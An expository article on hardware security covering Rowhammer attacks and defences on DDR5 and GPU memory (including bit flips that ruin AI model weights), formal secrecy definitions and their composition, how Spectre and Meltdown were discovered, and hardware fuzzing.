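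Kim and colleagues preferred to refresh neighbouring rows at random. Each time a row closes, the memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the chips, refreshes one of the two rows beside it with a small probability *p*. Each neighbour therefore has a *p*/2 chance of being refreshed, and the chance that it gets no refresh during *N* activations is (1 − *p*/2)^*N*. With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 100,000, this is about 2 × 10⁻²². In their simulations, the average slowdown was only 0.2%, even with *p* at 0.005.

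This method has two weaknesses. First, *p* has to rise as chips become more sensitive. If 5,000 activations were enough to flip a bit, the original *p* would give a failure about one time in twelve. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020, and has been between 5,000 and 12,000 in recent tests of DDR5, the current standard. The newer figures count activations on both sides of the affected row, so the comparison is not exact. A DDR5 chip allows up to 620,000 activations in its shorter refresh interval of 32 milliseconds, so the attacker's margin has grown considerably.

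The second weakness is that the controller has to know which rows are neighbours. Cojocar and Leong describe two practices that hide which rows are adjacent. Manufacturers number rows in an order that differs from their physical arrangement, and they replace defective rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. Both practices are harmless to software and make chips better or cheaper, but they can cause the controller to send a protective refresh to the wrong row.

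#### Target Row Refresh and Phoenix

Manufacturers put their main defence inside the memory chip, where the layout of the rows is known. Target Row Refresh, or TRR, detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers, some using fuzzers, found ways to keep it from tracking the dangerous one. Manufacturers also kept the details of TRR secret, so outsiders had to reconstruct each version before they could evaluate it.

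DDR5 came with an improved TRR and error correction inside the chip, and for some time it resisted attack much better. Google then paid for new test boards, and its researchers joined a team at ETH Zurich to work out how the new TRR operated. They found that it had far fewer blind spots than earlier versions, but still had some. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices tested. On a standard desktop computer with default settings, the attack gained full administrative control in as little as 109 seconds.

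The Phoenix team announced the attack in September 2025. SK Hynix made all 15 devices, and SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* cautions against assuming that other makes are safe. It also reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4%.

#### Counting every row

The more thorough repair is to give every row its own counter. Kim and colleagues considered this in 2014 but thought it too expensive, because a computer has millions of rows. In April 2024, the memory industry's standards body, JEDEC, added per-row counters to the DDR5 specification (*ARTA*, 2026). The chip counts each row's activations and can make the controller pause when a count gets too high.

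This feature, per-row activation counting, is optional in DDR5. Current DDR5 systems did not support it in 2025, when Google described the Phoenix work in *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*. Taneja and Qureshi estimate that it reduces performance by about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking. They also expect today's vulnerable modules to remain in use for more than a decade, because large data-centre companies have begun to move memory from retired servers into new ones.

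Microsoft has taken a different approach with Sigries, a defence in the memory controller of its Azure Cobalt 200 server chip. Sigries normally counts activations with a small tracker. When too many rows are busy for the tracker to follow, it switches to random refreshes like those that Kim and colleagues proposed, and later it switches back. Each mode is secure if a row enters it with no activations left over from the other. But a row can carry hundreds of activations from the random mode into the tracking mode, which starts counting from zero. Microsoft's engineers had recognised a danger in the switch to random refreshes and limited it, but they thought the switch back was always safe.

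Taneja and Qureshi calculate that under a suitable attack Sigries would fail after about a second on average, compared with 13 years for random refreshes alone. Microsoft has not published the settings, so they had to estimate them. The real figure may differ, but the flaw in the reasoning does not depend on the exact settings. Two defences that are each secure on their own were insecure when combined, which makes this a clearer case of emergent failure than Rowhammer itself.

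### Graphics processors and the weights of AI models

Most AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which have their own memory. While a neural network runs, that memory holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Earlier work had shown that bit flips in an ordinary computer's memory could make a network less accurate or plant a hidden behaviour in it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate GPU, causing eight on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

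The effect of a flip on a weight depends on which bit changes. The networks in the experiment stored each weight in 16 bits, as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that gives the precise value. A flip in the fraction changes the weight only slightly, but if the highest bit of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, the weight usually becomes 65,536 times as large, so that 0.01 becomes about 655. A single weight that large can dominate everything the network calculates from it.

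The researchers tried four of their flips on five networks that identify the subject of a photograph. For each flip and network, they made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. One flip in the highest exponent bit reduced the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing among 1,000 labels would give. Average accuracy across the five networks fell from 71.26% to 0.08%, and eight attempts were usually enough to cause nearly all of this loss. Two of the four flips were in the fraction and had almost no effect, even in the worst attempt.

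The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns using the same GPU and to share its memory. Error correction also had to be off, as it was by default on many systems. The team could not do comparable damage to networks with 32-bit weights, because none of its flips fell on the right bit. Nvidia recommended turning error correction on. Lin and colleagues found that doing so slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

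Attacks in 2026 went beyond the models. *GPUBreach* (2026) altered the GPU's address tables and used them to take control of the host computer. This worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched on.

Error correction did not stop the attacks for long either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, compared with 16 in the first attack. With so many flips, some inevitably fell close together. In the parts of memory they tested, the researchers found 387 pairs that error correction could detect but not repair, and two groups of three that it could not reliably detect. With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes to recover from each crash.

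They also gained administrative privileges on the A6000 with error correction on. One reason is that the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to stop after it detects an error it cannot repair, and programs can still use the corrupted data during that time. The rest of the system relies on the GPU stopping immediately. Meltdown depended on a similar delay between a permission check and its effect.

All these cards use GDDR6 memory. Larger AI processors such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 use a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. The GPUHammer team found no flips on an A100, but that is weak evidence of safety. Earlier laboratory tests had flipped bits in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory after about 20,000 activations. The A100 may have needed a different attack, or its built-in error correction may have hidden single flips.

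## Why can correct parts make an insecure whole?

When parts are combined, secrecy is harder to preserve than correctness. An adder that gives the right sum on a test bench also gives the right sum inside a computer, so engineers can usually judge a part by its specification. But a part can meet its specification exactly and still leak secret data, and two parts that leak nothing separately can leak it once they are connected.

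### Contracts that leave out time

Each layer of a computer relies on the layer below to keep what Andrew Myers of Cornell University calls a contract, a specification of everything the lower layer may do. A layer "refines" the specification if it only does what the specification permits. Myers told the 2018 workshop on Spectre that people had generally thought such contracts were enough for security (National Academies, *Beyond Spectre*, 2019). Spectre showed that they were not, because the contracts ignored how long instructions take.

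A lock with a four-digit code has the same problem. Its specification is simply to open if all four digits match and otherwise stay shut. Suppose the lock compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. It responds correctly to all 10,000 guesses. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first digit is right, so someone who can time it precisely enough can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses. Testing whether the lock opens only for the correct code would not reveal this flaw.

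Power use can leak secrets in a similar way. Kocher, who also discovered attacks based on power measurements, explained to Yost how this happens. A processor's transistors draw varying amounts of power as they switch. When the processor runs software that uses a secret key, for example to protect a payment, these variations can reveal the key, even though each layer of the design hides the details of the one below. A dishonest payment terminal could use them to extract the keys from a customer's card.

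Myers proposed contracts that limit what can affect the time an instruction takes. If an untrusted program can observe that time, it must not depend on the contents of sensitive memory. Instruction times can otherwise vary, so a chip can still have caches. Bob Blakley of Citigroup asked how this differed from older architectures such as IBM's System/360. Myers answered that those had no timing guarantees, whereas the new design controls timing.

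Myers's team built two fairly simple processors on this principle. They added information-flow rules to the code that defines the hardware, and the compiler for that code rejects any design with a timing leak. Using this method, they found leaks in how one processor speculatively fetched instructions. The added security did not greatly affect performance, but neither processor had the full speculative execution that Spectre exploits. Myers acknowledged that the approach might not scale to commercial chips. Other researchers have developed leakage contracts, which state precisely what a processor may reveal through side channels.

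A contract that covers only timing leaks does not forbid leaks through power consumption. Whoever writes a contract still has to know which physical effects an outsider can measure, and can easily miss one.

### How a device can obey the rule and reveal the secret

Even a specification that covers timing can permit a leak. Suppose it allows a read to take anywhere from 4 to 300 clock cycles. A chip that takes 4 cycles when a secret bit is 0 and 300 when it is 1 obeys this rule on every read, but anyone who can time the read learns the bit.

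*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses an even smaller example, simplified here. A device holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. Anyone who knows only the specification and the output learns nothing about the secret. Two engineers each build a device to this specification. Device A always outputs 0, and device B always outputs the secret bit.

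| Secret | Output | Specification | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allows it | does it | does it |
| 0 | 1 | allows it | never | never |
| 1 | 0 | allows it | does it | never |
| 1 | 1 | allows it | never | does it |

Both devices meet the specification, but device B reveals the secret every time. The specification protected the secret only because each output was possible with either value of the bit. Device B allows only two of the four combinations of bit and output, so each output reveals the bit.

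Such leaks can come from details that engineers add when they build something, such as a cache that isn't in the specification. McLean (1994) points out in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* that removing possible outputs can by itself also open a channel that previously carried no information.

This is awkward for engineers because they routinely remove possibilities. They start with a loose specification and make it more exact in stages until they can build it. This is safe for most requirements, because if every behaviour the specification allows is acceptable, a device that does only some of them is acceptable too. Secrecy is different because it can depend on what else the device might have done.

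### Why a test has to compare runs

The standard formal definition of secrecy is noninterference, which means that secrets must not affect what an outsider sees. In the original version, by Goguen and Meseguer, some users have access to secrets and others do not. Deleting every command from the first group must not change what the second group sees. Judging one run of the system therefore requires comparing it with another run without those commands.

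Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. They describe a system by the set of all its possible runs, *T*. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in *T* is also in *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it only if *T* itself is in *H*. For example, a promise that response time will average under one second across all runs is a hyperproperty, and a single slow run doesn't show that the promise has been broken.

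The table shows why a single run cannot reveal the leak. When the secret is 0, both devices output 0, so a tester who sees only that run cannot tell the safe device from the leaky one. Checking whether the output equals the secret doesn't help either. *Noninterference* (2023) gives an example in which a program's public output happens to equal the secret, although the program never used the secret to calculate it. The check would wrongly reject this program, and it would pass a program that output the secret plus one.

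A tester can find the leak by changing only the secret and comparing the results. Device A outputs 0 both times, but device B outputs 0 and then 1. For Spectre, the tester would run the victim program twice with different keys and the same requests. The final registers that an outsider can read would match, but the contents of the cache would not. A Spectre attacker can learn a byte from one run only by comparing it with hypothetical runs, using the program's code to work out which location each of the 256 possible values would lead to.

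Two runs are enough only if the system is otherwise predictable. A device that outputs random bits may give 0 on one run and 1 on the next without revealing anything. One solution is a stricter rule called observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start also look the same throughout. A single pair of runs can show that a system breaks this rule. A specification that meets the rule still meets it after engineers make it more exact, because that only removes possible runs, which cannot create a new offending pair. But the rule also forbids harmless randomness, such as an operating system switching between programs at unpredictable moments unrelated to any secret.

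Other definitions allow randomness and require only that certain alternative runs be possible. No finite number of observations can show that a system violates such a definition, because the missing run might still occur. In practice, testers have to collect many runs for each secret and compare them statistically, much as Spectre attackers repeat their noisy measurements.

Some leaks involve more than two runs. Suppose a system splits a key into five shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs a different share in each run. Any four runs can be harmless together, but the fifth gives an observer the last share needed to reconstruct the key.

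Engineers can also run two copies of a system side by side with different secrets and treat the pair as one larger system. A single run of the larger system contains both runs they need to compare, so they can use ordinary proof methods. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works with any fixed number of copies, as long as that many runs are enough to expose a violation. The drawback is that if the original system has a million possible states, two copies have a million million. Myers told the workshop that testing for leaks is very difficult, and that fuzzing for them would be slower than fuzzing for ordinary errors because it has to be more thorough.

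### Connecting parts that keep secrets

McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting systems that each satisfy noninterference can produce a system that does not.

A small encryption device shows how this can happen. The device takes two secret bits, *a* and *b*, and generates a random bit *r*. It publishes *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. It also sends *r* through a secret output so that the intended recipient can decode the message. Because *r* is random, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are, so an outsider learns nothing about them.

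Somebody now connects the secret output to the input for *b*. The wire only carries a secret from one protected place to another, but it makes *b* equal to *r*, so the device publishes *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*. The two copies of *r* cancel out, so the device publishes *a* whether *r* is 0 or 1.

The device and the wire both work correctly, but the device's security proof assumed that *b* was independent of *r*, and the connection made that assumption false.

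#### When secrecy survives

In the example, an output of the device returns as one of its inputs. This is feedback, the main source of trouble. McLean examined several definitions of secrecy and three ways of combining systems. Secrecy generally survives when two systems are merely placed side by side. It also seems to survive when one system passes its output to a second and receives nothing back, provided the second satisfies the same definition as the first or a stronger one. With feedback, some definitions still hold, but for others the result depends on the details of the systems.

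In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved a conjecture by McCullough that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

Another option is to demand more of each part. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described a property called restrictiveness, which limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. A system built from restrictive parts is itself restrictive. McLean proposed a simpler alternative, separability, which requires that any possible sequence of secret events be compatible with any possible sequence of public ones. Two separable systems connected with feedback form a separable system, but the requirement is quite strict. For example, a separable system cannot record public activity in an audit file and send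 that file out on a secret channel.

These theorems also assume that the parts fit together. McLean's analysis requires that whatever one system sends is acceptable input for the other. If a designer has analysed a part only for certain inputs, the analysis does not apply when another part sends it something else.

The choice of definition still matters in practice. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* studies a condition that Jif, SPARK Examiner and several other program-checking tools enforce. The condition prevents a program from putting secrets into its public output, but allows a secret to determine whether the program continues or stops producing output. This exception exists partly because it makes programs with loops easier to accept.

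Suppose one program sends a public message if a secret number is even and otherwise sends nothing. It satisfies the condition, because silence doesn't count as a difference. Now add a second program that sends a public tick at intervals forever. If both programs regularly get a turn to run, an outsider who keeps receiving ticks but never the message can infer that the number is odd. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that the condition can fail when programs are combined so that each regularly gets a turn.

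They also show that a stricter condition, which forbids leaks through silence, still holds when one program's output goes to the others. In their model, every part must always be able to accept input and produce output. But the stricter condition can fail if a program immediately receives its own output as input. The model also leaves out timing, so a system that meets all these requirements could still have a leak like Spectre's. CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2015), a research project page, called building secure systems from parts with known security properties "an important and unsolved problem".

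Spectre is not quite an example of McCullough's result, because although the cache and the branch predictor were correct, nobody had shown that they prevented leaks. A shared cache fails noninterference on its own once the definition includes timing, because one program's reads change how long another's take. McCullough's result is more relevant to the repairs, because a manufacturer could make every part secure and still have to check the whole. Microsoft's Sigries defence against Rowhammer had a similar problem, since its two modes were secure separately but not together.

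### Counting the interactions

Even engineers who know what to look for may have too many combinations to check. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, but the number of groups of three rises almost tenfold, from 120 to 1,140. Spectre needs four things at once, and twenty parts form 4,845 groups of four.

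Kocher used the count of pairs to argue that risk may grow with the square of a system's complexity, because many bugs come from interactions between components. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 1% chance of interacting dangerously, independently of the others. A system of ten parts would have a 36% chance of containing at least one dangerous pair, and a system of twenty would have an 85% chance.

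But in a well-designed system most pairs of parts never interact. If each of twenty parts exchanges data with only three others, there are 30 connections instead of 190, and doubling the number of parts only doubles the connections. Interfaces also reduce the number of pairs to check. If a designer divides the twenty parts into four groups of five, and each group communicates with the others only through a single interface, there are 10 pairs to check within each group and 6 between the groups, or 46 in all.

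Kocher accepts that engineers need interfaces, because somebody designing a dialogue box cannot think about every transistor in the computer. But an interface gives its users a simplified picture of a component, and the details it hides can still affect security. Kocher also said that Intel doesn't really know what Microsoft is doing, and that neither knows what Adobe is doing, although each relies on assumptions about the others.

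The smaller count also includes only the connections that designers intended. If twenty programs share a cache, each can affect how long the others' reads take, so all 190 pairs can interact even if the programs never exchange data. The number of pairs is therefore an upper limit on pairwise interactions, and systems come closer to it as their parts share more hardware. An interface reduces the number of interactions that matter for security only if it also blocks these side effects.

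One way to block them is to stop sharing hardware. Galen Hunt of Microsoft Research told the workshop about Azure Sphere, a line of small chips for internet-connected appliances. Its subsystems are physically separate, with no shared memory or processors. The core that protects the device's keys has its own memory, no cache and no speculative execution. Myers thought this kind of isolation could satisfy contracts that cover timing. It also makes the core slower, which matters much less in an appliance than in a data centre.

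## Who found the flaws, and why so late?

Kocher told the National Academies workshop that speculative execution had existed for almost 30 years by 2018 and had been widespread for 15 to 20. Nobody reported Spectre to a manufacturer until June 2017. By the time Spectre and Meltdown became public in January 2018, at least three other groups had reported one or both of them.

### Jann Horn and the processor manuals

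Jann Horn was 22 and worked for Project Zero, the Google team that had shown in 2015 how to exploit Rowhammer. In late April 2017 he began reading Intel's processor manuals, which run to thousands of pages. *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) reports that he only wanted to check that the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. He read that data the processor fetches on a wrong guess stays in the chip's cache. He knew the research on timing the cache, so he realised first that his code might leak secrets this way, and then that other code might too.

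A colleague, Felix Wilhelm, pointed Horn to related work on branch predictors. Researchers had shown in 2016 that one program can affect another's predictions, and Wilhelm had extended their method to virtual machines. They and Wilhelm had used the effect to find where a victim's code sits in memory. Horn saw that an attacker could also use it to steer what the victim speculatively runs, an attack that became Spectre v2.

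The findings Horn reported to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1 did not include Meltdown. He and his colleagues had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly, but Horn (2018) writes that they "thought that it was unlikely". They tested the idea later, found that it worked, and reported it before the end of July.

### Anders Fogh's negative result

Anders Fogh, a malware analyst at the German company G DATA, had suspected such a flaw for almost a year. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018), he traces the idea to August 2016, when he and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology presented an attack that revealed where the kernel was in memory. The two discussed the theory late into the night. Gruss told the Taipei Times that he had thought chipmakers would have found such a glaring hole during testing.

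Around the new year, Fogh made the connection to speculative execution. In March 2017 he got a Spectre-style demonstration working on his laptop while sitting in the audience at a conference. Later that month he pitched the idea to the Graz team, but they were sceptical and everyone had other work to finish.

Processor research was not Fogh's job, and he did most of it after hours. In July his climbing partner was injured, which gave him more free evenings, and he tried the attack now called Meltdown. He found that the processor went on running later instructions after a forbidden read of kernel memory, leaving traces in the cache. But the traces suggested that those instructions had received a zero instead of the secret. In *Negative Result*, Fogh (2017) concluded on July 28 that Intel's chips probably withheld the forbidden value. He also warned that he had opened a "Pandora's box", because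 discarded work left readable traces and speculation continued across the boundary between programs and the kernel.

Giorgi Maisuradze and Christian Rossow of Saarland University independently reached the same wrong conclusion. *SPECULOSE* (Maisuradze and Rossow, 2018), submitted in October 2017, showed that speculation leaks information and used the leak to locate the Linux kernel in less than three seconds. They too tried to read the kernel's data, saw zeros, and wrote that the attack was "fortunately not possible". The chips they studied included Intel's Haswell generation. Horn's Meltdown attack worked on a Haswell processor, but only under a condition that his team had not fully identified, so a competent experimenter could easily miss the attack.

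### Graz, Cyberus and Kocher

The Graz researchers had meanwhile written KAISER, the patch that later blocked Meltdown. They meant it to stop programs from finding the kernel's location, a fairly modest threat. In the autumn they noticed that engineers at Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard to get it into Linux, sometimes without explaining why. According to Gruss, Amazon had found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, but still wanted every Linux user to have it.

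The team concluded that the companies must know of a much worse attack. On Sunday, December 3, they ran their own tests, and Meltdown worked. They told Intel the next day.

Fogh's post led Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer at the security company Cyberus Technology, to the same flaw. He discussed the post with friends in Dresden one evening in late November, then went home and had working code by two in the morning. Cyberus told Intel at about the same time as the Graz team. On December 13, Intel told both teams that Horn and others had already reported the problem.

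Kocher found Spectre independently and learned of Google's work only after reporting his own. In 2017 he left a full-time job at the chip company Rambus and began to study how processors trade security for speed. He started experimenting after a colleague asked whether speculative execution had security implications.

These discoveries were therefore less of a coincidence than they looked in January 2018. Prescher started from Fogh's failed attempt, and the Graz team started from repairs that Horn's report had prompted. But Horn had reported Spectre before Fogh published, and the Saarland researchers worked independently of both.

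### Why several people got there at once

Fogh compares processor research to mapping unknown territory. Researchers start from published work, go a little further and add what they find to the map, so everyone at its edge sees much the same gaps.

Fogh traces the groundwork for Meltdown to research on cache timing from around 2005. In 2014, Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published a much more precise way to observe another program's use of the cache. A 2013 paper had already shown that a processor does much of the work of a forbidden kernel read before it reports an error, which reveals the kernel's layout but not its data. Several 2016 papers, including one by Fogh and Gruss, extended this work, and others examined the branch predictor. Fogh thinks this left Meltdown as "a single blind spot on the map".

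*SQUIP or Why We Need to Study Processors Like Nature* (Gast and Gruss, 2023) gives a similar timeline. Researchers used the cache to recover encryption keys in 2006, to spy on other virtual machines in 2011 and to locate the kernel in 2013. By 2015 they could run such attacks from JavaScript.

In 2015 and 2016, Fogh and Gruss had also repeatedly found that they were working on the same problems, including how to use the timing of memory chips as a side channel, and they eventually decided to collaborate. This makes the convergence of 2017 look fairly normal for the field. Still, Fogh drew his map afterwards, when he knew where the gap was. He admits that most people didn't believe there was a flaw there, and that someone else would choose different papers for the map.

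### What the earlier warnings covered

After the announcement, people found older papers that seemed to have predicted the flaws. The most cited is *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (Sibert, Porras and Lindell, 1995), which examined Intel's processors for use in secure systems. It described design features with unexpected effects, as well as reported errors in particular chips. It also argued that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software, and that growing complexity made this harder to justify.

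One item in the paper's list of flaws resembles Meltdown. Dave B (2018) quotes it in *Speculation & meldown. Nothing new!*, a message to a FreeBSD mailing list, as a warning that prefetching "may fetch otherwise inaccessible instructions" in a mode for running old programs. A reader commenting under Schneier's *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) adds that the paper warned of a covert timing channel in the cache, a route by which two cooperating programs secretly pass information. Spectre's victim does not cooperate, however, and the quoted item does not explain how to learn what the processor has fetched. The paper also came out six months before the Pentium Pro, Intel's first processor to run instructions out of order.

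Work from about 2005 showed that an attacker could read the cache without the victim's cooperation. Colin Percival's *Cache missing for fun and profit* described how a program could monitor another program sharing its processor core and recover an encryption key from the pattern of cache use. This technique became one of the two parts of Spectre. But it revealed only which locations the victim actually used, so programmers could protect a key by making sure that the memory locations a program read never depended on it. That defence relies on the processor running only what the program tells it to, which is not the case during speculation.

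Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee of Princeton University identified speculation itself as a channel in their 2006 paper *Covert and Side Channels due to Processor Architecture*. Their example was Intel's Itanium, which let software request data before the data was certain to be needed. If a request failed, the processor would note the failure instead of stopping the program. Two programs could use these failures to signal to each other, so this was again a covert channel, in which the sender chooses what to send. Wang and Lee did not show how an attacker could make another program fetch its own secret when the processor guessed wrong.

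A warning from December 2016 came closer in time and subject. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2016) tested how well processors could clear the traces that one program leaves for the next. They found no effective way to clear the branch predictor on recent Intel chips, and emptying all the caches did not close the cache channels on either Intel or Arm designs. They called for a new contract between hardware and software. They were still studying how leftover traces leak information, and Horn went further by using those traces to control the victim. Yarom was among those who reported Spectre the following year.

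Intel had also published a central fact in its own manuals. According to the passages Horn quotes, a read can run speculatively "before preceding branches are resolved", and data can enter the cache even though the program never properly accessed it. Intel gave this as technical guidance for programmers, some of it in a guide to making software faster, so a reader thinking about speed would have had no reason to be alarmed.

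### Testing the explanations

Kocher told the workshop that few security experts specialise in hardware and few hardware designers specialise in security, which he thinks partly explains the delay. Schneier (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, adds that the people with the right skills were too busy with ordinary software flaws. Later events support this, because researchers found more flaws once they had a reason to look. By November 2018, one team had demonstrated seven new attacks of the same general kind.

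But Intel did have people with both kinds of knowledge. Ernie Brickell led its research into cache side channels and ran a team that reviewed the security of new designs. Brickell told the workshop that the team found and fixed many problems in proposed features, but "did not review what was carried over from older chip designs", according to the National Academies.

That rule probably seemed efficient for a small team, since the older parts had been in use for years. But it could miss Spectre even if every review was excellent. When speculation was new, nobody had published a practical way to spy on another program through the cache. By the time somebody did, speculation was an old feature and no longer due for review.

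We can't tell whether Brickell's team would have found Spectre if it had looked. University researchers also knew about cache timing and speculation, and they took another 12 years to find it.

#### Speed, money and new uses

Kocher and the panel's moderator, John Manferdelli of Northeastern University, pointed out that speed is easy to measure and security is not. A manufacturer can advertise a number for a chip's speed but has no comparable number for its security. This helps explain why manufacturers spent so much on speculative execution and so little on looking for ways to attack it.

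Money explains less about researchers outside the industry, who had no chips to sell, but it still affected them because few people would pay for research on CPU flaws. "CPU bugs don't pay the bills," Fogh wrote, and Kocher began his study only after leaving his full-time job. Google was unusual in paying people like Horn to look for flaws in other companies' products.

The way people used computers had also changed. Manferdelli recalled that engineers in the 1980s did not consider timing a risk, because they could keep a machine off the network. Kocher said that chip designs still reflect the age of the personal computer, when a machine had one user and no network connection. An attacker on such a machine would have found almost no one else's data to steal. Cloud computing and web pages that run code gradually made the same designs dangerous, so there was no obvious moment to reconsider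 them.

#### Secret designs

Outsiders complained about secrecy long before Spectre. In *Re: trusting the processor chip* (1996), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, a reader of the 1995 paper recalled that Intel had released fewer bug reports with each new processor and none for the Pentium. Maisuradze and Rossow call many details of processors "corporate secrets" that researchers have to reconstruct by tedious experiment. MIT lecture notes from 2026 contain the same complaint, that manufacturers publish advice on making programs fast but few details of how the chips work.

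Secrecy slowed work on Spectre v2 because Horn's team had to work out how Intel's predictor selected its entries by experiment, with help from other people's published measurements. But secrecy doesn't explain well why people took so long to find Spectre v1 and Meltdown, which required much less knowledge of the chip's internals. Intel's own engineers had the designs, and they don't seem to have found either flaw before Horn did.

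### Failure of imagination, or known and discounted?

For most of the 20 years, engineers seem to have missed the flaws because they took it for granted that discarded work could do no harm. Even in 2017, Maisuradze and Rossow wrote that the only known drawback of speculation was slightly higher energy use. The specifications left out timing, so Intel (2018) could truthfully say that a processor could be vulnerable and still work within its intended specification. Arm gave Horn a similar statement.

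By 2016, however, a few people had imagined Meltdown and dismissed it. Fogh continued despite his doubts. Michael Schwarz of the Graz team recalled thinking that it would be such a big mistake by Intel "that it can't be possible". Horn's team also thought it unlikely at first. The Graz researchers assumed that Intel had tested for the problem, but the Intel team best placed to test for it was not reviewing old features.

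Something similar may have happened between hardware and software engineers. Clive Robinson, another commenter under Schneier's November post, wrote that hardware engineers like him had known about weaknesses below the instruction set and assumed that software engineers knew too. This is one man's memory after the event, and he does not claim to have known about Spectre specifically. The discoverers' accounts contain no evidence that Intel knew before June 2017.

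Rowhammer fits "known and discounted" better, since memory manufacturers already tested for disturbance between cells.

Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) reports that very capable people looked for Meltdown on vulnerable hardware in the summer of 2017 and came close, but still missed it. This is a good reason to doubt that either flaw was as obvious as it seems once explained.

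### What the discoverers had to work with

This was red-teaming with modest resources. The Taipei Times counted at least ten discoverers around the world. They used ordinary computers, public manuals and published papers, and needed no access to Intel's designs. Prescher and his colleague Werner Haas had both worked at Intel, which may have helped them, but they started from a public blog post.

Finding the flaws took an unusual mixture of knowledge. An attacker has to understand how to time cache accesses, roughly how a processor speculates, and which protections software relies on. Horn also had to know Linux well. He had not found suitable vulnerable code in the kernel, so he supplied his own in one of the small filters that Linux accepts from ordinary programs. This let him read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second.

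Whether people believed in the attack seems to have mattered as much as what they knew. Fogh credits much of his persistence to encouragement in February 2017 from Thomas Dullien, known online as Halvar Flake, who had helped write the first Rowhammer attacks. The Graz team heard the idea in 2016 but did not pursue it for a year. Once the behaviour of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had convinced them that a serious attack existed, they got it working in a day, and Prescher got it working in one night.

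A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, even when two capable groups fail independently and agree on the reason. Publishing the failure was still useful, because Fogh described his reasoning in enough detail for Prescher to pursue it.

The manufacturers and software companies kept Horn's report private for seven months, much longer than the usual 90 days, so that they could prepare fixes. But they had to make their changes to Linux in public. The Graz researchers inferred from those changes that there was an undisclosed flaw to look for, and a hostile group could have done the same.

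## What has fuzzing found?

For several years after Spectre and Meltdown became public, researchers looked for related flaws largely by hand. Microsoft's *Hunting speculative information leaks with Revizor* describes how they studied documentation, read patents and experimented on one generation of chips after another, making slow progress. Fuzzing automates much of this work, but someone still has to decide what counts as a leak, and that decision limits what a fuzzer can find.

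### How a hardware fuzzer works

A hardware fuzzer's generator writes short programs at random or alters earlier ones. The fuzzer runs each program on a finished chip or a detailed simulation of the chip's design, and an oracle checks whether the run was correct. Many fuzzers also use feedback. If a program exercised circuitry that no earlier program had reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

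A simulation runs more slowly than a finished chip, but it lets the tester see every wire in the design. On the chip, the tester can observe only what reaches the outside, such as how long a read takes or the totals in the chip's built-in performance counters.

The oracle is the hardest part to design. Software often crashes when something goes wrong, so a software fuzzer can wait for a crash. Hardware "does not inherently 'crash'" (de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues, *Phantom Trails*), so most hardware fuzzers also run each program on a trusted model of the architecture and check that the registers and memory match at the end. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (Geier, Hajipour and Reineke, 2025) points out that this method cannot detect Spectre, which leaves the registers and memory correct.

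A fuzzer can instead compare two runs of a program on different data, but many of the differences between them are harmless or at least expected. If a program uses a number to look up an entry in a table, a different number will put a different part of the table in the cache, and careful programmers already allow for this. An oracle that reported every difference would flag almost any program.

A leakage contract solves this by specifying which differences a chip may reveal. The fuzzer first checks, on a model of the architecture, whether the contract permits the two runs to look different. If it does, the fuzzer discards the pair. Otherwise it runs both on the hardware, and any difference an attacker could observe is a violation.

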